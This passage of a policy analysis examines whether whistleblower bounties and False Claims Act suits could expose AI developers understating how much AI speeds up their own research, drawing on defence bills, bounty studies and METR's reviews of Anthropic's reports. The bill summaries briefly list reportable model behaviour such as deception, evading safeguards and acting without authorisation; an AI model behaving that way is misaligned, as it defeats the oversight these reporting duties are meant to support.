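AI developers now sell enough to the military to make a contract case realistic. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four of them, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. In May 2026 it reached agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to use their AI on classified networks. It left out Anthropic after a dispute over how the military could use the company's models. Anthropic therefore has less military business over which a relator could sue, although its internal acceleration is better documented publicly than any other developer's.

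The $200 million figures are ceilings. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's contract in June 2025, it committed only about $2 million. The False Claims Act applies to what a company bills, so the amount at stake may be much smaller than the ceiling.

These contracts would support a suit over an understatement only if they required developers to report their internal acceleration, or something that depends on it. The full terms are not public, and general procurement rules do not require such reporting.

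### The Banks and Gillibrand bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. According to Vincent, it would require AI companies with Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more to report on their security, on who can access their models and on worrying model behaviour. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate.

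Section 1634 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June, contains a version of this plan. It applies to contractors that have or are seeking AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total with the Defense Department. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the three years before such a contract, or use a model from a developer that has. A software firm that builds a military product on another company's model would therefore have to report too, and the department could require it to get the necessary information from the developer. If the developer lied to the firm, knowing that the firm would pass the lie on, a relator could argue that the developer had caused a false claim.

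The contractor would have to submit its first report with its bid, then certify at least every 90 days that the report "remains accurate and complete in all material respects". Section 1634 does not offer insiders a bounty, but the False Claims Act could. A false report in a bid could make the later invoices false, because the company would have won the contract by deception. Each false certification would add new evidence, signed on a known date by someone who can be asked what they knew.

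Internal acceleration is not on the list of things to report. The list covers staff vetting, access to models, theft and sabotage, as well as the capabilities and behaviour of the models themselves. Two of its items come close:

- Contractors must report the capabilities of their most powerful models that are relevant to national security, "as determined by the Secretary". The Secretary of Defense could decide that the ability to automate AI research is one of them. But that would still not require a figure for internal acceleration. The item may also cover only models used for the department's contracts, which would leave out an unreleased model that a developer uses only for its own research.
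- They must report "materially concerning model behavior" such as deception, evading safeguards or acting without authorisation. An AI system that speeds up research exactly as its developer intended does not obviously fit this description.

The department could ask for more, because the list is only a minimum, but the regulations have to protect the military from risks that arise from contractors' security practices. A developer could argue that the speed of its research has nothing to do with security. The department could reply that a company has to protect its research differently when AI agents do most of it, but it would be easier if Congress explicitly named research speed.

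An earlier bill by Gillibrand does come close to naming it. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on 2 June, would write a reporting duty into the Pentagon's contracts for advanced AI models. Its list of reportable behaviour includes "automated research and development toward increasingly powerful artificial systems" where this poses a significant risk and the department does not already know about it. The developer would have to report within seven days of discovering something a reasonable person would consider material. The duty would cover any model the contractor has developed, not just those it sells to the military.

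An insider could use this wording if a developer's models had begun doing much of its research and the company had said nothing. It would be less useful against a company that reported the automation but understated its effect, because the bill does not require a measure of acceleration. The defence bill lists much of the same worrying behaviour but omits the words about automated research. If it became law in that form, a developer could argue that Congress had seen the broader wording and chosen not to adopt it.

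None of this was law in early November 2026. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had only got through committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). As of 3 November, work on the final version had not begun (Federal News Network, 2026, *The terms that govern how companies bring innovation to government*). The two chambers may not agree on a reporting duty. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Ronny Jackson offered in June, would only have the Pentagon give AI contractors voluntary guidance on insider threats. Even if section 1634 became law in December, the Pentagon would have 180 days to write the regulations, so the first certifications would probably come in the second half of 2027.

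A proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation addresses internal acceleration more directly. It would require developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). But as with SB 53, a false disclosure under a general disclosure law would not be a false claim unless the developer also made it to get or keep federal money.

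### Would the Pentagon have cared, and what did it lose?

Suppose a future contract requires a developer to report its internal acceleration. The developer reports 1.5, its own evidence shows 2.5, and an insider sues. The developer's best defence would probably be that the false figure was not material. It could say that the Pentagon was buying a model to summarise intelligence reports, that the model worked well, and that nobody at the Pentagon had ever turned down a supplier over the speed of its research. If the Pentagon learned the true figure and kept paying, as it might well do if the military relied on the model, *Escobar* would make the suit very difficult to win.

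The insider could reply that a developer whose research is going about two-thirds faster than it admits will soon have much more powerful systems to protect from spies, which affects whether the Pentagon can trust it with classified work. The insider's case would be stronger with evidence that officials had used the figures to decide which companies needed closer supervision. The developer might also point to press reports about its acceleration, but these would not prove that the Pentagon knew the report was false. When *Escobar* returned to the First Circuit, the court distinguished hearing an allegation from knowing it to be true.

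The government can try to settle in advance whether a false report is material by addressing materiality in the contract. A January 2025 executive order requires contractors to agree that complying with anti-discrimination law is material to the government's payment decisions for purposes of the False Claims Act. The Pentagon could add a similar clause about AI developers' reports to its contracts. Under *Escobar*, a court would treat the clause as evidence of materiality but would still look at how the department behaved.

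The amount a developer would owe is just as uncertain. If the model did everything the Pentagon paid for, the government may have lost nothing. In the SAIC case, the D.C. Circuit ruled that a jury must account for the value of the work the government received. If the jury found no loss, a developer that sent 12 monthly invoices would owe only the penalties, between about $172,000 and $343,000. If the government joined the suit, the insider would get between $26,000 and $86,000. If a court instead treated an entire $100 million contract as the loss, the developer would owe $300 million plus penalties, and the insider would get at least $45 million. An insider would have to decide whether to sue without knowing which outcome was more likely.

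Grants can be more favourable to relators, because the government often gets nothing usable in return. In a 2009 case over research grants to a small battery company, the Fifth Circuit treated the full value of the grants as the government's loss.

The table applies these rules to a developer that reports an internal acceleration of 1.5 when its own evidence shows 2.5.

| Where the false figure appears | Could a qui tam suit succeed? | Why |
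|---|---|---|
| A summary of catastrophic risk sent to California's Office of Emergency Services | Almost certainly not | The developer asks for no money, and it owes no penalty until a court imposes one. |
| A voluntary risk report on the developer's website | No, unless the developer also uses the report to win or keep federal money | Publishing a report is not a claim for payment and does not avoid a debt. |
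| A report that a Defense Department contract requires | Yes, if the figure mattered to the department's decision to pay | The invoices are claims, and the developer's own estimate shows that it knew the figure was false. The recovery could be small if the model worked as promised. |
| A progress report for a federal grant to study how AI speeds up research | Yes, and this is the strongest case | The government is paying for the figure itself, so a false one is probably material, and the loss could be the whole grant. |

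## Evidence on whether paying whistleblowers uncovers more fraud

Qui tam suits have recovered more than $60 billion since 1986, but some relators would have come forward without a bounty, and officials would have found some of the fraud on their own. To learn what the payments add, researchers have studied whether bounties produce more reports, whether reports improve enforcement, and whether companies misreport less as a result. A programme could attract more reports and still fail to prevent fraud, for example if officials cannot tell good tips from bad ones.

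### More reports where a bounty is available

The best-known evidence that bounties produce reports comes from Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009). In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, they studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits, excluding those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, and read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the fraud. Employees did so in 17% of cases, auditors in 10% and the SEC in 7%.

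In health care, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues attributed the difference to qui tam suits, because the government pays for much of American health care and employees there can often sue under the False Claims Act. A smaller share of lawsuits were weak in health care than in other industries, which is evidence against the idea that bounties attracted false accusations. Regulation didn't seem to explain the gap either, since employees in other regulated industries were no more likely than average to reveal fraud. The gap also remained after they controlled for the number of management layers in each industry, which affects how much employees see of what executives do.

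However, the published percentages imply that employees revealed fewer than ten of the health care frauds, so a few cases could change the result considerably. Health care workers may also be more willing to report fraud because it can harm patients. And the sample contains only discovered frauds, so employees could account for a larger share in health care either because they reported more or because auditors and journalists found less.

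The same problem affects a figure that supporters of bounties often quote. In surveys by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, about four in ten frauds come to light through a tip. Suppose a large company finds 40 frauds a year through tips and 60 through audits. If it cuts its audit staff and then finds only 20 through audits, the share found through tips rises from 40% to 67%, even though tips haven't increased. In addition, most of the frauds in these surveys are thefts or deceptions by employees against their own employer, and the tips usually go to a manager or a company hotline that pays nothing. The figure is good evidence that people inside an organisation know about fraud, but it doesn't show whether paying them uncovers more of it, because it doesn't compare people who could earn a bounty with people who couldn't.

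Experimenters can compare reporting with and without a reward by offering one to some participants and not to others. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, did this with 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They put some participants in small "firms", each with a manager and two employees who shared a pot of money. The manager could double the pot by breaking the law, which took money from six other participants who played the public. Each employee decided in advance whether to report a manager who did this. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In half of the experimental conditions, the whistleblower also received $5, for a net gain of $2.50.

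The experimenters also varied whether the public knew that the crime cost them money, and whether they could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. The table gives the share of employees who chose to report:

| | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of the harm, no faces | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of the harm, faces allowed | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of the harm, no faces | 23% | 21% |
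| Public aware of the harm, faces allowed | 18% | 57% |

The reward raised reporting by 31 to 40 percentage points in three of the four situations and made no difference in the fourth. Each percentage is based on about 26 people on average, so the exact size of the effects is uncertain. A more serious limitation is that reporting always led to punishment, and the reward always arrived within the session, which lasted about an hour. An IRS whistleblower, by contrast, may risk a career for a payment that comes ten years later or not at all.

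In another laboratory experiment, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) found that rewards, fines for staying silent and even a simple instruction to report all made people more likely to report, and that fines had the strongest effect. A legal duty to report, backed by fines, might therefore prompt more reports than a bounty. But outside a laboratory, a prosecutor would have to prove that the silent employee knew about the fraud, and employees who feared a fine might try to avoid finding out.

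### Lowering the cost of speaking

In the sample of large corporate frauds, 82% of the employees who came forward and whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. If fear of such losses keeps people silent, reducing the losses should bring more reports even without a bounty.

*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used differences in unemployment benefits between American states to test whether employees report more when they have less to fear from being fired. Higher benefits reduce the income an employee loses by being fired. When states raised them, employees filed more complaints about workplace safety. Many employees can see a safety hazard, while only a few executives would recognise accounting fraud in a balance sheet. But the result shows that reducing what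 employees lose if they are fired can increase reporting, even without a bounty.

Dyck and colleagues found no such effect from the retaliation protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, as the share of frauds that employees revealed did not increase after it became law. Their data end in 2004, so they may have missed a slow change. The two results are also compatible, because a dismissed employee can usually collect unemployment benefits within weeks, while someone who relies on retaliation protection must first win a legal dispute with the employer. Protection may do little to encourage reporting if employees don't expect it to help them pay their bills.

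### Whether money displaces moral motives

A bounty could reduce reporting if people who would have acted on conscience don't want to be paid for it, or don't want others to think they did it for money. Economists call this crowding out.

Kesselheim and colleagues (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 relators who had brought qui tam suits against drug companies. The relators' main motives were integrity, justice and altruism, and all of them said the bounty had not motivated them to sue. Half reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. Bankhead (2010), in a report on the study, noted that the relators may have given answers that made them look good or misremembered what they had felt years earlier. The sample also leaves out people who sued and lost, because the Justice Department had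 joined every suit and recovered money.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied a wider variety of whistleblowers, drawing 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, at least 33% had a grudge and 27% had a financial motive; some had more than one. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57%. The ranges reflect cases where the public record was unclear.

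Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them; three filed suits under the False Claims Act and one filed a retaliation complaint. Most of the others had no bounty to respond to, so the low figure for financial motives does not show that money is unimportant.

Beri and Baker also acknowledged that their sample contains only well-known people whose reports succeeded, so it cannot show what distinguishes them from colleagues who stayed silent or weren't believed. Selecting famous cases could also distort the retaliation rate. If retaliation made a case three times as likely to become famous, and only a third of all whistleblowers suffered it, 60% of the famous ones would have suffered it. The same kind of bias probably explains why just 13% of the sample sought anonymity, because whistleblowers who remain anonymous are less likely to become well known.

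The interviews with relators are better evidence on crowding out than the famous cases, because every relator had a bounty available. They indicate that people who stand to gain a lot of money can still act on conscience, or at least believe that they did. But neither study can show how many people a bounty deterred, since those people never became whistleblowers.

Experiments can detect such people, and the results are mixed. In the Santa Barbara experiment, the reward failed only when the public knew about the harm but could not respond to the whistleblower. Butler and colleagues suggested that employees in this situation already had a strong moral reason to report, which the money displaced, but they had not designed the experiment to test this. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, another experiment, also found that financial incentives can discourage reporting in some contexts.

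A field experiment in which employees of Afghanistan's education ministry could confidentially report absent colleagues gave clearer evidence that rewards can reduce reporting. When the experimenter gave examples of the penalties absentees might face, 15% of employees reported a colleague without a reward, but only 10% did so with one. When the experimenter guaranteed that reports would have no consequences, the reward raised reporting from 6% to 12%. The employees apparently didn't mind being paid for information but disliked being paid to harm a colleague. An insider might be less reluctant to report a large company than to report a co-worker, although a case against a company often harms co-workers too.

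A bounty can crowd out some moral motives and still increase reporting overall. Suppose a share *m* of insiders would report without a bounty, and that the bounty deters a share *d* of them but persuades a share *a* of the rest. Reporting increases if *a*(1 − *m*) > *dm*. If one insider in ten would report without a bounty and the bounty deterred half of those, it would have to persuade more than about 6% of the others for reporting to increase. Crowding out is therefore a bigger danger where many people would already report, or where the bounty is too small to persuade anyone new.

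Another option is to pay someone other than the whistleblower. In an experiment by Kelly, Lennard and Tian, these "prosocial" rewards increased people's willingness to report and were no less motivating than cash. They might suit insiders who want their report to do some good but would be embarrassed to profit from it.

### Larger penalties in cases with a whistleblower

More reports are useful only if they help the authorities. In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) tested whether cases end differently when an employee has blown the whistle. They used 934 complaints from 2002 to 2010, in which employees alleged retaliation for reporting financial misconduct, and a second source to identify which SEC and Justice Department cases over false financial statements had involved a whistleblower. Those cases brought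 higher penalties for companies and employees, and longer prison sentences for guilty executives, than cases without one. The authorities also started proceedings sooner.

CFO, a magazine for finance executives, gave figures from the study shortly before its publication. Of 658 cases, 22.5% involved a whistleblower. When a company had to pay, the predicted penalty averaged $30.7 million with a whistleblower and $8.7 million without one. Prison sentences averaged 41.9 months with a whistleblower and 22.5 months without one. The researchers cautioned that a few extreme cases strongly influence these averages.

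Whistleblowers may also be more likely to come forward about the worst frauds, which would bring heavier penalties anyway. The researchers adjusted for many signs of seriousness, including how widespread the misconduct was and whether the company cooperated, but could not adjust for everything a prosecutor knew. Their sample leaves out tips that led nowhere, so it would miss failures like those at the IRS, which drops some valid claims for lack of staff or time.

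Many of the whistleblowers in the study gave evidence only after an investigation had begun, and their involvement was still associated with tougher outcomes. This supports the SEC's practice of paying for significant help with an existing investigation as well as for the original tip. But the study does not test whether payment improves the evidence. The complaints date from before the SEC's award programme began operating, so most of these employees had little prospect of a bounty. People who come forward for money might bring equally good evidence, or more of them might bring weak evidence.

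Many weak reports could make enforcement worse. In a laboratory experiment on protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, unfounded claims made participants playing prosecutors less inclined to investigate, which weakened the deterrent effect protection was meant to have. The experiment concerned protection, but bounties could have the same effect if they attracted many unfounded claims.

### Less misreporting after bounties arrive

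Deterrence is hard to measure because nobody can count the frauds that remain hidden. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that collapsed after the Enron scandal. These companies came under unusually close scrutiny, which exposed frauds that had begun earlier. If two thirds of fraud normally stays hidden, a drop in detected frauds could mean either that companies are cheating less or hiding it better.

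Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, therefore used a score that estimates from a company's financial statements how likely it is to have manipulated them. Because the SEC programme applied to all listed companies at almost the same time, their comparison group was companies already exposed to whistleblower rewards under state law. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia had false claims acts that could reward people for exposing fraud at companies in which the state's pension funds had invested. For companies without such investors, the SEC's bounties were a new threat.

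Berger and Lee's sample covered more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*. After the SEC programme started, the estimated probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22% at the newly exposed companies, relative to the others. These are relative reductions from a fairly low base. If 11.2% of large companies were committing fraud, a 17% reduction would lower that to about 9.3%. Berger and Lee also found that the probability fell by 11.5% when companies first became exposed to the state laws, and that it fell more where whistleblowers could earn more.

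That last result is some of the best evidence that the payments themselves deter fraud, since Congress and the states introduced bounties and retaliation protection together, which makes their effects hard to separate. But the score is only a proxy for fraud. It depends partly on a company's performance and outside financing, which can change without any change in its honesty. Wiedman and Zhu (2023), in *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program*, also found that fraud in financial reports became less likely after the programme began.

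Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, allows a more direct measurement because it has a record of every bill. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) examined four groups of successful qui tam suits, each about one kind of overbilling, and used spending on similar care that the suits did not concern to estimate what Medicare would have spent without them. Over five years, actual spending was $18.9 billion lower than this estimate, a saving about ten times the $1.9 billion that the defendants paid in settlements. The federal government spent less than $108.5 million on handling whistleblower suits of all kinds in 2018.

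A typical suit probably saves much less. In an earlier version of the paper, Leder-Luis explained that the four groups were the most valuable for which Medicare data were available. One involved the hospital chain Tenet and extra payments for unusually expensive patients, which hospitals could obtain by inflating their prices. These payments fell even at hospitals that nobody had sued, according to Marginal Revolution's *Privatizing Law Enforcement* (2025). Deterrence may explain the drop, but Medicare also tightened the rules for these payments in 2003. The study also measures the effects of particular suits, not of having a bounty law. Without one, government lawyers might have brought some of the same cases.

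In more recent work on Medicare, *Reducing Waste through Anti-Fraud Enforcement*, Howard and Leder-Luis (2026) studied suits accusing hospitals of admitting emergency patients who did not need to stay. Hospitals often respond to such suits that their doctors, using professional judgement, thought admission was appropriate. Using differences in the timing of the suits, the study found that they reduced admission rates by 3.6 percentage points and saved Medicare about $1.3 billion over five years, without an increase in deaths. The result concerns the effect of lawsuits, whether or not a whistleblower prompted them, but it shows that an accusation of fraud can change behaviour even when the underlying decisions are open to dispute.

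Tax studies have found similar results. After New York allowed qui tam suits over state taxes in 2010, researchers compared hundreds of companies there with similar ones in neighbouring states, using data from 2005 to 2015. Texas McCombs' *Protecting Tax Whistleblowers Pays Off* reports that companies' effective state tax rates rose by 7.1% after the law, and by 34.9% among those that had avoided tax most aggressively. The state gained an estimated $281 million a year, although some companies with little business in New York closed locations there. The law also protected whistleblowers from retaliation and made defendants pay the whistleblowers' legal fees, so the bounty may not explain the whole increase. Some of the tax avoidance that companies gave up may also have been legal.

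In Israel, a whistleblowing scheme deterred tax evasion for a while even though the scheme itself barely functioned. The tax authority launched its "Justice Hotline" in February 2013 with a large media campaign. Amir, Lazar and Levi (2018), in *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Tax Collections*, analysed monthly income tax receipts from 2008 to 2016. Receipts from corporations rose significantly after the launch, while receipts from employees, whose employers deduct the tax, changed much less. The increase occurred only in industries the tax authority considered prone to evasion.

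The authority did not have enough staff to use the tips, and the hotline directly brought in almost no money. Companies seem to have paid more because they expected someone to report them and the authority to act. In 2014 the press and Israel's State Comptroller revealed how little the hotline had achieved, and receipts from corporations fell again. Other economic changes could have contributed to the rise and the fall, but only if they mainly affected industries prone to evasion. The study compares having a hotline with not having one, so it does not show whether paying the callers would have helped.

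### How much of this applies to AI developers

Almost all of this research concerns financial fraud. Investigators can compare a hospital's bills or a company's accounts with what actually happened, and courts can measure the losses. If an AI developer understates its internal acceleration, there may be few records outside the company and no obvious financial loss, so studies of overbilling are only indirect evidence of whether paying whistleblowers would uncover such an understatement.

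The size of the bounty is one reason for caution. In the sample of large corporate frauds, whistleblowers in three successful qui tam suits that had settled received an average of $46.7 million. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, so if California offered a 30% bounty, a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 for reporting a single false statement. Berger and Lee found stronger deterrence where whistleblowers could earn more, so payments more than a hundred times smaller are unlikely to have the same effect.

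The hospital admission suits are closer to a dispute over AI research because they involve expert judgement. But a hospital admits thousands of patients, and an unusual pattern can suggest that something is wrong even if each decision is defensible on its own. A developer might produce only a few estimates of its acceleration each year, so investigators would have no comparable pattern to examine and would depend much more on insiders.

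The Israeli experience probably applies more easily to AI developers, because it concerns what companies expect from the authority that receives the tips. The state offices that handle AI safety reports are new. If developers believed these offices could investigate a tip about research speed, they might report more carefully even before anyone earned a bounty. The effect could disappear, as it did in Israel, if developers learned that nobody there could assess such a tip.

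A developer that feared whistleblowers could also respond to a bounty by no longer estimating its internal acceleration, or by discussing the estimates only in conversation. Hospitals can't avoid creating records in this way because they have to bill Medicare to get paid, so their safest response to a qui tam suit is to bill honestly. The developer would be less likely to file a report that its own documents contradicted, but the government would know no more about how fast the developer's research was going. Researchers would also struggle to tell this response from greater honesty, because they have no equivalent of Medicare's billing records to check developers' reports against.

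## What an insider could prove about understated AI acceleration

The closest case so far to an exposed understatement came from METR rather than a whistleblower. During 2026 METR compared what Anthropic had published about AI's effect on its research with evidence from inside the company. It criticised the evidence behind one of Anthropic's risk reports and the wording of another.

### The February report's staff survey

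In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The models already did so well on most of its autonomy tests that the tests no longer showed the models' limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

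METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found several problems with this survey. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 49%. The question appeared under a label about capabilities that "we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards a low answer. Five people still gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they meant, and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR had no reason to believe that these conversations put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of them.

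One of the five participants never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic nonetheless wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR called this a miscount, expected Anthropic to correct it, and published a second version of its review that took the expected changes into account.

METR also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately. In a trial it ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR further objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people merely chose the direction.

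Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own tests supported this conclusion, as did some of the non-public material Anthropic supplied, and nobody had credibly reported the model automating a risky field of science during months of public use. The survey was weak evidence for a conclusion METR thought was correct, so an insider who leaked it would have exposed poor methods but not an understatement.

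### Eleven weeks of access

METR's next investigation was much more thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for data analysis, but did not pay METR.

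METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The score rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa notes, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about task difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. METR got a ratio of 1.4 when it included other developers' models.

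These figures measure how fast the models improved for any reason, while internal acceleration counts only the part due to AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in pace by October 2026. If the pace of progress doubled, for example, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the original. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but one researcher it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

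Outsiders can't check the 80% guess, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. The company also removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities research, before METR had reached a conclusion about it.

In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter sent to a committee of the British House of Commons on 4 December, White (2026) wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Anthropic refused to give the committee the unredacted report, citing commercial sensitivity. White, who runs the company's British and Irish business, accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify.

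### Two versions of the August report

During the same project, METR compared a private version of Anthropic's August risk report with the public one. In the public version, the company stated that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate of the speedup was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

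According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". METR does not appear to have alleged that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

A prosecutor would find this a hard case. Anthropic told the public that the figure was below two, and its central estimate was below two. It also thought this estimate was probably too high, so it must have put the chance of exceeding two at less than half. The public didn't learn how close the estimate was to two or how unsure the company was. METR's later finding that progress had doubled doesn't settle the matter, because it describes October and the pace could have risen after July.

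METR's staff found the discrepancy without any prospect of a bounty. They counted as insiders only because Anthropic had invited them in and given them the document. Anthropic could also decline their requests and redact what they wrote. Bot Mutiny reports that METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A developer that intended to deceive regulators could choose not to invite METR, or could withhold the private version. Invited evaluators are therefore most useful at companies willing to be checked, while a bounty could also reach employees of companies that are not.

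### Records that could show an understatement

An employee without METR's access would probably hold only some of the relevant records:

| Record | Who probably sees it | What it could prove | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey results | The team that ran the survey; respondents know only their own answers | The company misreported the answers or left some out | Some staff misunderstood the question or misjudged how much AI helps them |
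| Internal benchmark trends | Researchers who train and test unreleased models, and their managers | Progress sped up earlier or more than the company reported | Another choice of models or benchmarks gives a different trend, or hiring caused the increase |
| Compute allocation | Infrastructure and finance staff, and research leaders | Extra computing power does not explain the faster progress | The company moved computing power between projects for unrelated reasons |
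| Dates of internal model use | Most staff for a widely available model, a small group for a restricted one | A stronger model was already in use when the company described a weaker one | The report covered models only up to an earlier date |
| Drafts whose figures changed before filing | The authors, their reviewers and the company's lawyers | Someone knew of a higher figure and chose to replace it | The authors found a mistake, received new data or removed a trade secret |

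Survey results are the easiest of these to misread, because people can be much faster at tasks that matter little. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. An insider could compare that number with a published acceleration of two and think the company was lying. Because speed and value can differ, METR (2026) separated them in a larger survey. Suppose AI produces in ten minutes a chart that would have taken a researcher two hours. The task went 12 times faster, but the research has gained very little if nobody would have spent two hours on that chart.

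Benchmark trends are better evidence of how fast the models are improving, but they don't show why. Compute records can help with that. If a developer tripled its spending on training in the year its models improved twice as fast, the extra compute might explain the whole speedup. If spending grew at its usual rate, AI is a more likely cause, though hiring or better ideas could be responsible. An insider would also want headcount records to check for hiring.

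Internal records can show that staff were using a model before its public launch. Suppose a developer reports in September that its best model speeds up research by a factor of 1.4, but most of its researchers have been using a much stronger, unreleased model since July. A dated internal announcement would prove when the stronger model arrived. It would not prove that the model had sped up research by more than 1.4, and the developer might answer that its report only covered models in use before July. Anthropic's August report had such a cut-off, on 15 July, so an insider would have to check a report's scope before comparing dates.

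Drafts are most useful for proving what the company knew. In the cybersecurity case against MORSECORP, the government relied on a much lower score that the company had received from a consultant and not reported. An insider would have similar evidence if a draft gave acceleration as 2.4, the later filing gave 1.6, and a comment written in between explained that 2.4 would trigger extra safeguards. Without the comment, the insider could show only that the figure changed, and authors also change figures for good reasons, as Anthropic was expected to do after METR pointed out the survey error.

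### A false fact, an omitted result and a disputed estimate

How much an insider can prove also depends on what is wrong with the self-report. A false fact is the easiest to prove. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that all 16 of the employees it surveyed put the chance of replacing a junior researcher below 50%, but the survey file shows that five of them chose a higher answer and that nobody spoke to them afterwards. The insider needs no expert, because anyone can count the answers. The developer could still argue that a survey of 16 people would not have influenced the regulator. Anthropic's miscount was also a false fact, but a much smaller one, since it concerned a single missing answer and the company itself told METR about it.

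A misleading omission is harder to prove, because everything in the report may be true. A developer might estimate its internal acceleration in three ways, get 1.6, 1.9 and 2.6, and report only that "our analysis found an acceleration of 1.6." The average of the three is just over two, and a reader who knew about all of them would probably worry more than one who knew only about the 1.6. To show that the omission was misleading, an insider would need evidence that the company took the other two estimates seriously. Minutes of a meeting at which research leaders planned next year's hiring around the 2.6 figure would be good evidence. If the minutes instead recorded that the 2.6 method counted some work twice, the company had a good reason to leave that estimate out.

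Competent people can look at the same data and disagree about an estimate. A developer might report 1.4 while a member of its staff argues for 2.6, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows that both figures could come from reasonable choices about the same benchmark scores. The staff member may be right and still have no misreporting to expose. The disagreement is evidence of an understatement only if the people who approved the 1.4 believed the higher figure themselves, for example if they used it to decide when the next model would be ready.

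Some disagreements about acceleration arise from different definitions. Cotra explains how researchers can speed up far more than research does. Progress comes from growth in training compute as well as better algorithms, so doubling its overall pace may require finding algorithmic improvements two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour when computing power is fixed, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raised this to perhaps ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. A memo stating that staff work ten times as fast could therefore be consistent with a filing that reports a twofold acceleration in overall progress.

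How much AI speeds up staff is also disputed. Anthropic's employees reported that the Mythos model had made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times, and suggested that well-informed people at the company would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

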